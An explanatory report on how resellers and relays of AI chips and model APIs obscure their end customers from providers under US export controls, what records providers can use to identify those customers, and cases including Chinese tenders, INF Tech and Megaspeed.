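# How resellers of AI computing hide their customers from the provider, and how providers can find out who they are

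## Who stands between an AI provider and the end user

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence own neither the chips nor the model. They buy the service from a company that has bought it from another, and it can be resold several times before it reaches them. The provider is the company whose chips or AI models do the computing, which may be a cloud company, a data center operator or an AI laboratory. The end user is the person or organisation that actually benefits from the computing. A reseller buys capacity from the provider and sells it on, alone or as part of its own product.

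The provider contracts with the reseller and invoices it. The provider often has no dealings with the reseller's customers and may not know their names. Wholesale works this way in most industries, and the arrangement is usually not a concern. It matters for AI computing because US export law and the providers' own terms exclude some users, who can try to buy through a company that is not excluded.

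### Rented compute and model access

Resellers sell two different things. The first is rented compute, known in the trade as infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The customer rents time on AI chips and chooses what software to run on them. It may train a new AI model from scratch, run one that it downloaded, or forecast the weather. The law firm Steptoe, in *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers*, quotes a US executive order of January 2021 that describes the customer as running software and storing data on rented servers while the owner maintains them.

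The other good is model access, the right to send requests to a provider's AI model and receive its answers, usually through an application programming interface (API). The customer's program sends a text, some instructions and the name of the model it wants. The provider's computers run the model and return an answer, along with a count of the tokens, or word fragments, used to calculate the charge. Each request includes an API key, a secret code that identifies the account to be billed. The customer never holds the model and cannot run anything else on those computers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) counts a company as a compute provider if its customers decide what the hardware does, and excludes services that offer only a preconfigured model.

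An excluded company needs many chips, bought or rented, to build a large model of its own, but it needs only a working API key to use the best model someone else has built. The two aims overlap because a company can collect a model's answers and train another model on them, a practice known as distillation.

A firm can also buy one good and sell the other, for example by renting chips, installing a freely downloadable model and selling its answers. Laboratories do this on a far larger scale. OpenAI has relied on Microsoft's data centers, and Anthropic has ties to Amazon and Google. A laboratory is therefore a customer in one market and a provider in the other. Anyone examining a reseller's account needs to establish early which good the provider sold and which one the end user received.

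### A chain from chip maker to end user

Take an invented example. A group of dental clinics in Portugal subscribes to a program that turns dictation into patient notes. The program's maker runs its own speech model on rented chips. These are the contracts behind a single dictated note:

| Seller | Buyer | What they sign for | What the buyer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Server builder | AI chips | A price per chip |
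| Server builder | Cloud company | Finished servers | A price per server |
| Data center owner | Cloud company | Floor space, electricity and cooling for ten years | Monthly rent |
| Cloud company | Reseller | Use of 1,000 chips for a year | A monthly fee, cheaper per chip than the hourly rate |
| Reseller | Software firm | Use of 40 of those chips, with technical support | A monthly invoice in euros |
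| Software firm | Dental clinics | The dictation program | A subscription per dentist |

Payments pass up this chain in return for computing passed down it, but each contract is only between two neighbours. The cloud company knows its landlord, its server supplier and the reseller, but has never dealt with the software firm. The clinics' fees reach it only as an unmarked part of the reseller's monthly payment. If the reseller sells under its own brand, the software firm may not know whose chips it is using either.

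If the software firm had chosen an AI laboratory's model, the dentists would probably not have noticed a difference. But the firm would have bought access to the model, directly or from a reseller, and the laboratory would have been the one renting chips.

Real chains vary mostly at the top. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) write in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that some buyers get chips directly from a designer such as Nvidia and others from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro. Others buy from hardware dealers, who get their stock from a handful of big distributors. There are many dealers, mostly small and spread around the world. It is also common for one company to own the chips and another to own the building. CoreWeave, the largest of the specialist AI cloud companies known as neoclouds, serves its customers from 49 data centers and leases nearly all of them,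 according to Measured AI's *Neoclouds*.

### Why companies buy through intermediaries

Customers use resellers for ordinary reasons. A small firm in Porto might want an invoice in euros that includes local tax, and someone to call when a job fails at night. A reseller that commits to 1,000 chips for a year pays less per chip than a firm that rents 40 by the hour, and it can pass on part of the saving. Most end users want a task done, such as typing up notes, and the computing comes as part of the program that does it.

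The shortage of AI chips also leads customers to intermediaries. *As Neocloud GPU Demand Surges, Partners Are Winning AI Deals*, a report in the trade magazine CRN, describes businesses that want far more AI chips than they can get, and neoclouds that run partner programs so that IT suppliers will bring them customers. A client that cannot buy chips, and cannot put its data in a big public cloud for legal or privacy reasons, has reason to pay a supplier that can get it access to a neocloud's chips. Marketplaces also match people who have spare chips with people who want to rent them. *Neocloud GPU-as-a-service (GPUaaS) providers*, by Analysys Mason, lists Vast.ai as one of these marketplaces.

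For model access, whether the laboratory can identify the user depends largely on whose API key is sent with the request. Some gateways forward requests under the user's own key, so the laboratory still has an account in that user's name. Other channels openly place a company between the user and the laboratory. Microsoft's Azure cloud sells OpenAI's models, and OpenRouter, a platform that offers many laboratories' models through one connection, discloses where it sends each request. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats both as documented channels.

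A relay is a server that forwards other people's requests to an AI model as if they were its operator's own, so the model's provider cannot see who the users are. The user sends a request to the relay and pays the relay, which picks a route, passes the request on, and returns the answer. A request may pass through several relays in turn. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *What the Middleman Delivers* that users can inspect the answer and their own account records but usually not what was sent upstream. Users therefore cannot be sure that their requests reach the provider.

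Users go to relays for lower prices, easier payment, or models that AI labs do not offer in their region. Price cannot be the only attraction, because ten of the 20 relays that Wu and colleagues tested charged the official price or more, though the 20 were not a random sample.

Zhang and colleagues reserve the term "shadow API" for a narrower group of services that sell access on their own credentials, do not document how they reach the model, and serve users in regions the laboratory excludes. They identified 17 such services. Individuals who did not clearly disclose who they were ran 15 of them, and only one of the 17 had a valid company registration, so a laboratory that traces an account to such a service may find no company to question.

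To a laboratory, an honest software firm can look much like a relay. A dictation program for dentists, built on a laboratory's model, also sends all its users' requests from one server under one key. But the firm sells its own product, which laboratories want their customers to do, while a relay sells only access to the model. The fact that many people share an account is therefore not enough to tell the two apart.

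### Why some users are barred

The legal exclusions began with chips in October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control office, restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and computers that contain them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justifies the restrictions by citing China's military modernization, including weapons of mass destruction, and human rights abuses. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes AI's role, stating that models trained on such chips can improve the design and use of advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants the computing power to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

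Officials also cited China's strategy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian industry and the armed forces share technology. The rules therefore depend on a company's nationality, since even a civilian buyer may pass its capacity to the military. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports* that since November 2023, a seller has needed a license to supply the most powerful chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the chips go to a third country. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the ownership chain. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also loosened its policy at times. In January 2026, it stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses for certain chips to China and began to judge them case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing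 Commodities*, 2026).

For years these rules covered chips as physical goods but not their use over the internet. According to a 2023 analysis by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, BIS regarded cloud computing as a service, and the export controls covered only goods, software and technology. It is still disputed whether the omission was deliberate. Critics call it illogical to forbid the sale of a chip but permit its rental. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Tan (2026) accepts much of this argument, because although an autonomous weapon needs its chips on board, remote chips are enough for training leading models or analysing intelligence. Tan also suggests that waiting may have let Washington see what Chinese firms were doing and hold a threat in reserve. The government has since narrowed the gap with a rule on data centers that serve Chinese-owned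 companies, in force since November 19, 2026. The rule is meant to align remote access with the existing limits on shipping chips, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

Laboratories also set their own exclusions. Anthropic forbids sales in regions it does not support, Zhang and colleagues report, and OpenAI warns that it may suspend accounts for using or reselling its API from countries it does not support. Users in China, Russia and Iran, among other places, cannot access OpenAI's API directly. Some laboratories also bar companies based on their ownership, wherever they operate. These restrictions are contractual, so a laboratory can change them without legislation.

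### Four legal situations

The same chain of companies can therefore be unobjectionable or criminal, depending on a few facts that the provider may not have.

Resale is lawful and disclosed when the reseller has permission to resell and the provider knows, or can easily find out, who the customers are. For example, the Portuguese reseller might send the cloud company a list of its clients every quarter.

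Resale can be just as lawful without the list if no contract requires one. The reseller then has a good commercial reason to keep quiet, since a cloud company that learned of the software firm could offer it the same chips directly. Far more contentious users have also stayed within the law. Tan cites INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data center in Indonesia, and Tencent, which made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for access to 15,000 chips. In May 2026 Tan called such rentals "perfectly legal". The customers' Chinese ownership did not make the rentals unlawful, whether or not every company up the chain knew the customer's name.

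A reseller can breach a provider's terms without committing a crime. If it sells access to a model to users in a country the provider does not serve, the provider can close its account and perhaps sue, even if the sale breaks no export rule. The end user may not know about the breach. A student who pays a relay for model access, for example, may never have read the terms that the relay's operator accepted.

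Whether anyone has broken export law depends on other facts: which chips are involved, who owns the recipient, whether BIS has granted a license, and what the seller knew. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what dealers later do with the chips unless they have "knowledge" that a dealer means to divert them. Warning signs create a duty to inquire, so a seller cannot avoid responsibility by refusing to look. The date also matters, because a rental to a Chinese-owned company that raised no export question in October 2026 may now require a license, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

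One reseller can hold several of these positions at once, even with the same customer. Finding an unnamed customer does not by itself prove a breach. To show a breach of terms, an auditor needs the contract and the customer's location or ownership. An export case requires the chip model, the ultimate parent company, the license history and evidence of who knew what.

### The comparison with money laundering

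Lawyers and policy researchers often compare this to money laundering. When the US government proposed identity checks on cloud customers, the law firm Freshfields used the term "anti-cloud laundering" in *Does the IaaS Order Represent the Emergence of Anti-Cloud Laundering Law* and judged both the problem and the remedy closely analogous to those in banking. In both cases, a respectable intermediary stands in front of someone the supplier would turn away, and the supplier sees only the intermediary. President Trump gave much the same reason when he ordered rules on such checks in January 2021, stating that foreign resellers make it easier for foreign actors "to access these products and evade detection" (GovInfo).

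The usual remedy, the know-your-customer (KYC) check, also comes from banking. It verifies who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, warn of "structuring", in which a customer spreads its work over several cloud companies to stay below a reporting threshold. Banks use the same term for launderers splitting up deposits to avoid reporting.

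But laundering presupposes an earlier crime that produced the money. A company that rents chips through a reseller may pay with lawfully earned revenue, and it hides where the service ends up rather than where the money came from. Sanctions evasion is a closer match, because there too an ordinary payment becomes unlawful because of who the other party is. The comparison with laundering also makes concealment look guiltier than it often is. Launderers hide the source of their money because it is criminal, whereas many resellers withhold names only to protect their business. Many of their customers break no law, so a provider that treated every unnamed customer as a suspect would suspect many lawful ones.

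Enforcement also differs from banking. Heim and colleagues note that there are far fewer companies able to supply computing for the most advanced AI than there are banks, which makes them easier to supervise, though this does not hold for the resellers below them. A bank that discovers a launderer can freeze the balance, but a computing provider can't take back chip time the customer has already used, and the customer keeps any model trained with it. Heim and Egan stress that the provider can still cut off the supply at any moment, which nobody can do with a chip already sold.

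## What a provider can see of a reseller's customers

A provider that cuts off a reseller also cuts off all of the reseller's customers, because they share one account and the provider keeps its records by account. Providers keep many such records. Heim and colleagues interviewed six computing providers in 2023 and 2024, read the privacy policies of several more, and found that providers routinely collect data for billing, marketing, maintenance and fraud prevention.

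Customers can fake much of what identifies them, such as a name, a billing address or the network address they connect from, but they can hardly alter the count of chips and hours they use. A provider therefore has good evidence of how much computing an account used and weaker evidence of who used it. When the account belongs to a reseller, even accurate identity records identify only the reseller.

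### Records of rented compute

A cloud company's account file typically holds the reseller's legal name, tax number, bank or card details and staff contacts, and sometimes copies of identity documents. An investigator can often use these details and a company register to identify the reseller's owners. The file and the payment records contain nothing about the end users unless the reseller opens a separate account for each of them.

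Providers bill usage in chip-hours, with one chip-hour being one chip used for one hour. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed using these totals to find the developers of the most powerful models. A provider can convert chip-hours into a number of calculations without looking at the customer's work. Egan and Heim assumed that providers know how much computing each customer uses, which is true for direct customers, but a reseller's total combines the usage of all its customers. No end user can have used more than that total through the reseller's account, but if a company buys from three resellers, its usage is split across three totals and mixed with other customers' usage in each.

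Cloud companies also measure the data that enters and leaves their machines. Heim and Egan note that chips training a model exchange little data with the outside world, while chips answering users' requests send a steady flow to many addresses. The provider can therefore tell roughly what kind of work the reseller's customers do. The addresses may include an end user's office, or only a gateway that carries all the reseller's traffic.

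Power readings help the provider estimate how hard the chips are working when it cannot measure this directly, but they reveal almost nothing about who the customer is. A service that answers requests usually gets fewer of them at night, so the hours when power use drops may suggest a time zone. However, this would be the time zone of the people using the service, who may live far from the company that runs it.

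The provider can log the IP address, time, device and language setting of anyone who uses its control panel, but with a reseller those people are usually the reseller's own engineers. End users log in to the reseller's panel instead. If they connect straight to a rented machine, the provider's network equipment can record the IP address they connect from. In comments on a proposed US rule, BSA (2024), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, objected to a duty to obtain the IP address from which a customer uses the service, because one customer may connect from dozens of places at once. BSA was defending its members against a costly duty, but the objection is sound, because someone who logs in from Singapore may work for a company based elsewhere.

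Providers see even less of what happens inside a rented machine. Some record how busy each chip and its memory are, but this is harder with "bare metal", a machine rented out without the provider's own management software, because the provider then controls only the network around it. Providers do not normally inspect the code and data on rented machines.

### One account with 800 busy chips

Suppose that a reseller's account shows 800 chips running continuously for 30 days, or 576,000 chip-hours. That total is the same whether the reseller's 40 customers have 20 chips each, or 39 of them have 5 each and one has the other 605.

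The provider sends the reseller the same bill whether customers split the chip-hours evenly or unevenly, and the reseller can truthfully report 40 customers in both cases. But the largest customer uses 14,400 chip-hours in the even split and 435,600 in the uneven one.

A customer of that size would normally have dealt directly with the provider. Heim and Egan wrote in 2023 that anyone who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the cloud company, which checks large buyers more closely. Here the reseller negotiates, and the company that takes three quarters of the chips is not involved. That share may also matter legally because, according to Morrison Foerster, the US rule of November 2026 on data centers with Chinese-owned customers covers "significant" computing.

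The account's size would not attract attention either. Heim and Egan calculated that a training run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order, would require at least 48,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days. The account has a sixtieth as many chips.

The provider may already have records of the traffic between its machines, which could separate the two cases. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results, while chips that work for different customers have little reason to communicate. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used these traffic patterns to diagnose slow training jobs on a large shared platform. The team, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei's cloud business, knew which machines each customer rented but not how the customer had divided them between jobs.

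Their program takes one minute of records from the network switches and notes every pair of chips that exchanged data. It joins pairs that share a chip into groups, until no two groups have a chip in common. Chips within one machine can communicate without passing through a switch, so the program then merges groups that occupy exactly the same machines. On a cluster of 2,880 chips it found 19 training jobs, and the people running them confirmed the result.

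If the same method found 605 of the reseller's chips exchanging data as one group, it would be very hard to believe that the reseller's chips were split evenly among 40 independent customers. Finding no such group would prove much less, because the method identifies jobs and one customer can run several. For example, a company that answers users' requests can run a hundred copies of a model side by side, each on a few chips, with little traffic between the copies, so its 605 chips would look like many small jobs. Jiang and colleagues also tested the method only on training jobs run by the platform's internal users, and a reseller's mixture of work may be harder to separate into jobs.

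To settle the matter, an auditor needs the reseller's assignment log, which shows which chips each customer had and when. According to Heim and Egan, customers rarely share an AI chip at the same moment, so a complete log should list each of the 800 chips once at any given time. The auditor can check the log against the provider's data. If 605 chips were training one model for one customer, a log that assigns 20 chips to each customer must be wrong. The auditor can also check the reseller's invoices, since at equal prices the customer with 605 chips should pay 121 times as much as one with five. The end user has its own copies of the contract, the invoices and the records of its jobs.

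Avellar and Grunewald propose regular audits in which a cloud provider adds up each customer's computing from allocation logs, bills and usage data, all linked to a code for that customer. An audit of this account would link all the computing to the reseller's code and again give the figure of 800 chips. The reseller would have to run the same audit on its own customers.

Even a complete and accurate assignment log might not show who ultimately controls or uses the chips. The 40 customers with 20 chips each could all belong to one ultimate parent, which the provider could learn only from ownership records. One of the 40 could be another reseller, and the provider would then need that company's log to identify its customers.

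### Records of model access

An AI laboratory starts with more information, because its computers must process the text of a request to answer it. It can also record the API key, the model's name, the token count, the time of each request and the network address of the server that sent it.

The provider can't learn anything about the end user from the reseller's secret key unless the reseller uses a different key for each customer. The network address usually belongs to the reseller's server, so requests from customers in Porto and Shanghai can come from the same address. A reseller could let its customers' devices contact the provider directly, but this would expose their addresses and require the reseller to put its secret key on those devices.

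A provider can learn about a reseller's customers as a group from the timing of requests. An account that serves Portuguese dentists should be busiest during Portuguese working hours. A second peak in the middle of the night might mean that the reseller also has users in Asia, or that it saves its bulk work for then.

Requests may also carry metadata, such as the name and version of the software that sent them. The reseller's program normally generates this metadata, so it describes the program rather than the customer using it. An end-user identifier, a stable code for each customer, would be more useful, but the provider receives one only if the reseller sends it.

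### Why the text does not establish who sent it

A provider can read every word of a request sent through a reseller, but it can't tell which person sent it, because the API key identifies only the reseller's account. For example, a request to polish a letter might end with the name and address of a dentist in Porto. The sender could be the dentist, her receptionist, a translator, a patient's lawyer who received the letter and wants to quote it, or a programmer testing the software with an old file.

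The language and subject of a request don't prove who sent it, either. An engineer in Shanghai and a student in Toronto might both ask about chip design in Chinese. Whether the laboratory may serve a user can depend on where the user is or who owns the user's employer, and people seldom mention either when they ask for help with a circuit. An employee of a subsidiary may not know which company ultimately owns it.

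The reseller may also change the text before it reaches the provider, which sees only what the last server in the chain sends. A dictation program adds its own instructions to each note, and a careful one removes patients' names before sending anything. A relay can change a request without telling the user.

The laboratory also cannot easily sort the requests by user. In a chat, the reseller's program often resends the earlier messages with each new one, so the laboratory can follow a single conversation. But the resent messages do not connect it to other conversations the same person starts under the same key. Repeated details can help. If the same internal project name appears in hundreds of requests over several weeks, they may well come from one organisation, and the laboratory can ask the reseller about that project.

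Identifying the customer behind a request requires the reseller's log, which matches the time of each request to a customer's account, and the details the customer gave the reseller at signup. If those details are false, even a correct match leads to a false name. The provider must also still have the text of the request, and some business contracts limit how long it may keep that text or forbid storing it.

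### Three views of the same service

The table below assumes that the reseller runs its own platform or server and passes no customer names to the provider.

| Record | Provider | Reseller | End user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller's identity and payments | Yes, as the reseller supplied them | Yes | The brand it buys from, and its own invoices |
| End user's identity and payments | No | Yes, as the end user supplied them | Yes |
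| Chip-hours | One total for the account | The total and each customer's share | Its own share |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, if it keeps the readings, but without customers' names | Only for machines it manages | Only for its own jobs |
| Data entering and leaving | Volume, timing and the address at the other end | The same for traffic through its gateway | Its own traffic |
| Logins | Mostly the reseller's staff | Its customers' users | Its own staff |
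| Code and data on rented chips | Not normally | Depends on how much of the software it runs | Yes |
| API key | The reseller's | The reseller's, and any keys it issues to customers | The key or password the reseller issued |
| Address a request comes from | The reseller's server | The customer's connection | Its own |
| Request and answer text | The version the reseller sent, and the model's answer | Both versions of each | What it typed and what came back |
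| Provider's identity | Yes | Yes, if it buys directly | Only if the reseller discloses it |

The reseller sees the most in most rows, and above all it can connect an end user's name with that user's activity. But a reseller that sells to another reseller cannot make that connection, because it sees only one customer and one total, just as the provider does.

### Why the gap is partly deliberate

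Much of what a provider cannot see is hidden by privacy protections that customers pay for. A hospital or a bank will put its files on someone else's computers only if the owner cannot casually read them. Encryption scrambles data in storage and as it crosses the network, so the provider can see only the volume, the timing and the network addresses.

Isolating customers, or tenants, from one another has a similar effect. Cloud companies divide machines into virtual ones, each with its own operating system and data, so that customers cannot reach one another's work. This also separates customers from the provider. When a reseller rents bare metal and divides it up itself, only the reseller's software records which customer has which part.

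Confidential computing further limits what the provider can see. Nvidia's H100 and many AMD and Intel processors have a protected area that keeps code and data secret even from the company operating the machine. The provider can still count chip-hours and measure power. Heim and colleagues suggest that the same technology could help with oversight by letting a customer prove a chosen fact about its work, such as which data it trained a model on, without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated such methods in commercial service. The provider would still need to verify the customer's name and owners separately, because these methods would only prove facts about the work.

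Contracts, as well as technical barriers, limit what a provider can see. Cloud companies generally promise not to open customers' data except to keep the service running or when the law compels them. BSA told the Commerce Department that providers "do not have visibility into a reseller's environment" and so could not judge whether a foreign reseller was making a good-faith effort to prevent misuse. This is a fair point about the reseller's customer list and software, but it is less persuasive as a claim that the provider sees nothing useful, since the companies Heim and colleagues interviewed often already collected data on chip activity and network traffic.

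In the United States, a privacy law called the Stored Communications Act restricts what providers may disclose to the government. According to BSA, authorities generally need a subpoena for basic subscriber details, a court order for other account records, and a warrant for the content of communications, with exceptions for emergencies and consent. But BSA also acknowledges that the Act lets providers give records other than content to anyone outside government. The Act is therefore a weak reason for a reseller to refuse to give its cloud company a list of customers.

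European data protection law is broader, because it covers the collection and use of personal data as well as its disclosure. Heim and colleagues warn that any monitoring scheme needs a solid legal basis for each purpose. Logins and identity documents are the most difficult because they concern individuals, while the name of a corporate customer is much easier to share.

Privacy concerns also affect how long providers keep evidence. The proposed US rule would have made providers keep identity records for two years after a customer last used or closed an account. BSA asked for at most 90 days, arguing that stored records attract thieves. Under that limit, an investigator who started six months after an account closed might find the records already deleted.

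Resellers also withhold customers' names because they fear losing those customers to the provider. The fear is reasonable, because Heim and colleagues found that providers use customer records to market new services. In the 800-chip example, a reseller that named its fortieth customer would be telling a competitor who uses three quarters of the reseller's computing. It might agree to give the name to an independent auditor, or to the provider's compliance staff if they promised not to share it with the sales team.

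Providers can also have a commercial motive not to ask about a reseller's customers, since they lose money if the question drives a large reseller away. US export guidance calls a deliberate refusal to look "self-blinding". Avellar and Grunewald give the example of an exporter that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what they want the chips for.

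## Cases involving rented AI chips

Journalists have identified some end users of rented AI chips from documents that a cloud company would not have in its account files. The earliest large study relied on documents that the buyers had published.

### Chinese tenders for cloud services

Chinese public bodies post many of their planned purchases on open databases. Baptista, Potkin and Freifeld, in *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals*, a Reuters investigation of 2024, reviewed more than 50 such documents. They found at least 11 state-linked bodies that had sought restricted US technology or cloud services. Four of the 11 named Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and reached it through Chinese intermediaries. The reporters describe four of the tenders in detail:

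| Buyer | Intermediary | Provider | What the buyer sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University | Yunda Technology | AWS | Servers with Nvidia A100 and H100 chips, for 200,000 yuan ($27,996) |
| Zhejiang Lab | None reported | AWS | Computing for its own language model, for 184,000 yuan (about $25,800) |
| University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), Suzhou institute | Hefei Advanced Computing Center Operation Management | Not named | 500 servers with eight A100 chips each |
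| Sichuan University | Sichuan Province Xuedong Technology | Microsoft Azure | 40 million tokens for OpenAI's models |

Zhejiang Lab told Reuters that it had not gone through with its purchase, but the reporters could not confirm this. Both AWS sums were small. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, Shenzhen University's sum would buy about 9,300 chip-hours. The reseller's account, with 800 chips busy, would use that many in half a day.

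The USTC tender was far larger, at 4,000 chips, and its supply chain is the least fully known. The procurement document named the intermediary but not the cloud provider, which Reuters could not identify. Without the provider's name, readers of the document can't tell whether the chips were in China or abroad. Tan later described all 11 bodies as using clouds in third countries, but Baptista and colleagues do not report where the servers were.

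US export rules did not cover cloud access at the time, so the rentals were lawful as far as anyone has shown. In May 2024, the month after the USTC procurement document appeared, the US government put the university on the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that need a license to receive US technology. The government cited the university's work on quantum computing with possible military uses and its role in China's nuclear program.

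The tenders show what the universities and the intermediaries knew, but not whether Amazon had the universities' names. Amazon replied that AWS complies with all applicable US laws, Microsoft did not respond, and Nvidia declined to comment on the deals. Two former Amazon executives told Reuters that the company had sales teams dedicated to Chinese clients. After the reporters asked for comment, Amazon deleted several promotional posts without giving a reason and added notes to dozens of Chinese-language posts, saying that some services were not available in its China cloud regions.

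The study is good evidence that Chinese state bodies bought US cloud services through intermediaries, but weak evidence that anyone meant to deceive the provider. The buyers had advertised what they wanted, and buyers can use an intermediary simply to pay in yuan.

### INF Tech's chips in Jakarta

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal described how INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health, came to rent 2,304 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* retells the Journal's account. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Californian company that builds AI servers. Aivres sold 32 racks of 72 chips each to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Indosat installed them in Jakarta by October 2025 and rented them to INF Tech.

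According to the Journal's sources, Aivres first found INF Tech as a customer, and Indosat bought the racks only after INF Tech had signed. Aivres, which built the servers, and Indosat, which operated the data center, therefore both knew which company would use the chips. Nvidia replied that its compliance team had evaluated and cleared its partners before they received shipments. That reply applies to Aivres and Indosat but leaves open whether Nvidia had heard of INF Tech.

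Lawyers told the Journal the deal was legal. Neither INF Tech nor Indosat was on the Entity List, and the chips never entered China. INF Tech said it does no research with military applications and complies with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said American and Chinese customers face the same rules.

Even in this open arrangement, the contract may not identify every end user. INF Tech's founder, Qi Yuan, also heads the AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai, and representatives of the university reportedly took part in the negotiations, but only INF Tech signed. The contract would not show whether Fudan's researchers also used the chips. Fudan was not on the Entity List either, so its use of them would not have changed the legal position in 2025, but use by a listed university could have mattered a great deal.

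Tan points out that 2,304 chips are enough to adapt a leading model but far too few to train a new one. Larger Chinese companies have rented more. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, appear to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers. Tan expects Chinese customers to use much of the region's new capacity under contracts of five to seven years. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), data centers that already supply such companies with significant computing power have 90 days to obtain a license.

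### Megaspeed's owners and customers

Nobody outside Megaspeed, a neocloud based in Singapore, has established who used all of its chips. Megaspeed rented space in other companies' buildings and filled it with its own servers, so it was itself the provider. Nvidia, the landlords, reporters and several governments tried to learn its customers' names.

Some reports accuse Megaspeed of helping move Nvidia chips into China, which would violate US export controls. Others describe chips that stayed in Southeast Asia while Chinese companies used them over the internet, which was generally lawful until November 2026. Much of the public evidence concerns this remote use, which does not prove smuggling. Megaspeed denies any violation.

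Even Megaspeed's ownership is hard to follow. According to a Reuters account of business filings, carried in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), the company was founded in 2015 as 7Road International and renamed in March 2023. Swiftdata, another Singapore company, founded in October 2023, owns all of it. The filings list the same two Singapore citizens as the only officers of both companies.

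Most reports treat Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, as Megaspeed's central figure, but an investigator who relied on the current list of officers would not have found her. Press accounts say she left as managing director in late 2023. However, Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) says she was chief executive when US agents interviewed her in June 2025, and Megaspeed says she left in August 2025.

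*The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) uses corporate records to connect Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment through a web of companies. This connection matters because the export rules for chips depend on where the buyer's ultimate parent is based. An export case would need to show who owned Megaspeed on the date of each sale, which past investment does not establish.

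### Who paid for Megaspeed's servers

Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to filings that AsiaOne describes. Its 2024 cash-flow statement records only $844,555 spent on investments, so it is unclear who paid for the rest.

Internal records that Reuters obtained contain 110 entries from 2024 and 2025 that add up to about $13.3 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). That total overstates Megaspeed's business because it includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions. Reuters could not establish which deals went through, who ultimately used all the equipment, or whether anyone obtained the export licenses that some deals may have required.

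Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, placed some of its largest orders with Aivres, the server builder that also supplied Indosat. Reuters reports that Aivres has ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the US blacklist. Four orders for servers with H100 and H200 chips total about $1.6 billion. At eight chips per server, the servers would contain about 52,000 chips, though some entries may overlap.

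Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba, appears repeatedly on the selling side. Two entries from March 2025 describe refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and $1.52 billion for 440, or about $3.45 million per system in each case. In July 2025, Speedmatrix agreed to pay Aivres about $3.2 million each for 249 systems with Nvidia's GB300 chips, excluding extra components. A deposit normally covers a fraction of what a customer rents, but these deposits were about as large as the price of the machines, so Apex appears to have been financing the hardware as well as renting it.

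One of the quantities also matches. An agreement with Apex covers 2,248 computing modules, and Speedmatrix's orders from Aivres include 2,248 servers with H200 chips. This could be a coincidence, but a company buying for a pool of customers would rarely order exactly the number that one of them had reserved.

Company filings pointed to this relationship. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) reports that Speedmatrix pledged IT equipment and intellectual property to Apex in June 2024 as security for its contractual obligations. The pledge was still active in November 2026. Culper Research, a US short-seller, had drawn attention to it in May 2026, alleging that Alibaba may have channelled billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's chips. Culper stood to profit if Nvidia's shares fell, which is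 a good reason to check its claims. The deposits in the internal records support the claim about financing but do not show that any of the chips were in China.

Apex's name does not identify the end user either, because Apex could be another reseller. Alibaba runs one of China's largest cloud businesses, so the chips could have served its own engineers or its cloud customers, and Megaspeed would not necessarily have known which.

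### Where Megaspeed's chips were

The US Commerce Department opened its inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June its agents visited the company in Singapore, according to AFP's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list the same month.

*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that found that Nvidia's count of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners was 50,000 short. In November 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything in place. In December it said it had found the missing hardware in other warehouses, but gave no number. Nvidia had also told Washington that it had visited eight data center operators. Two of them said they had no Megaspeed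 hardware, and Nvidia declined to comment on this.

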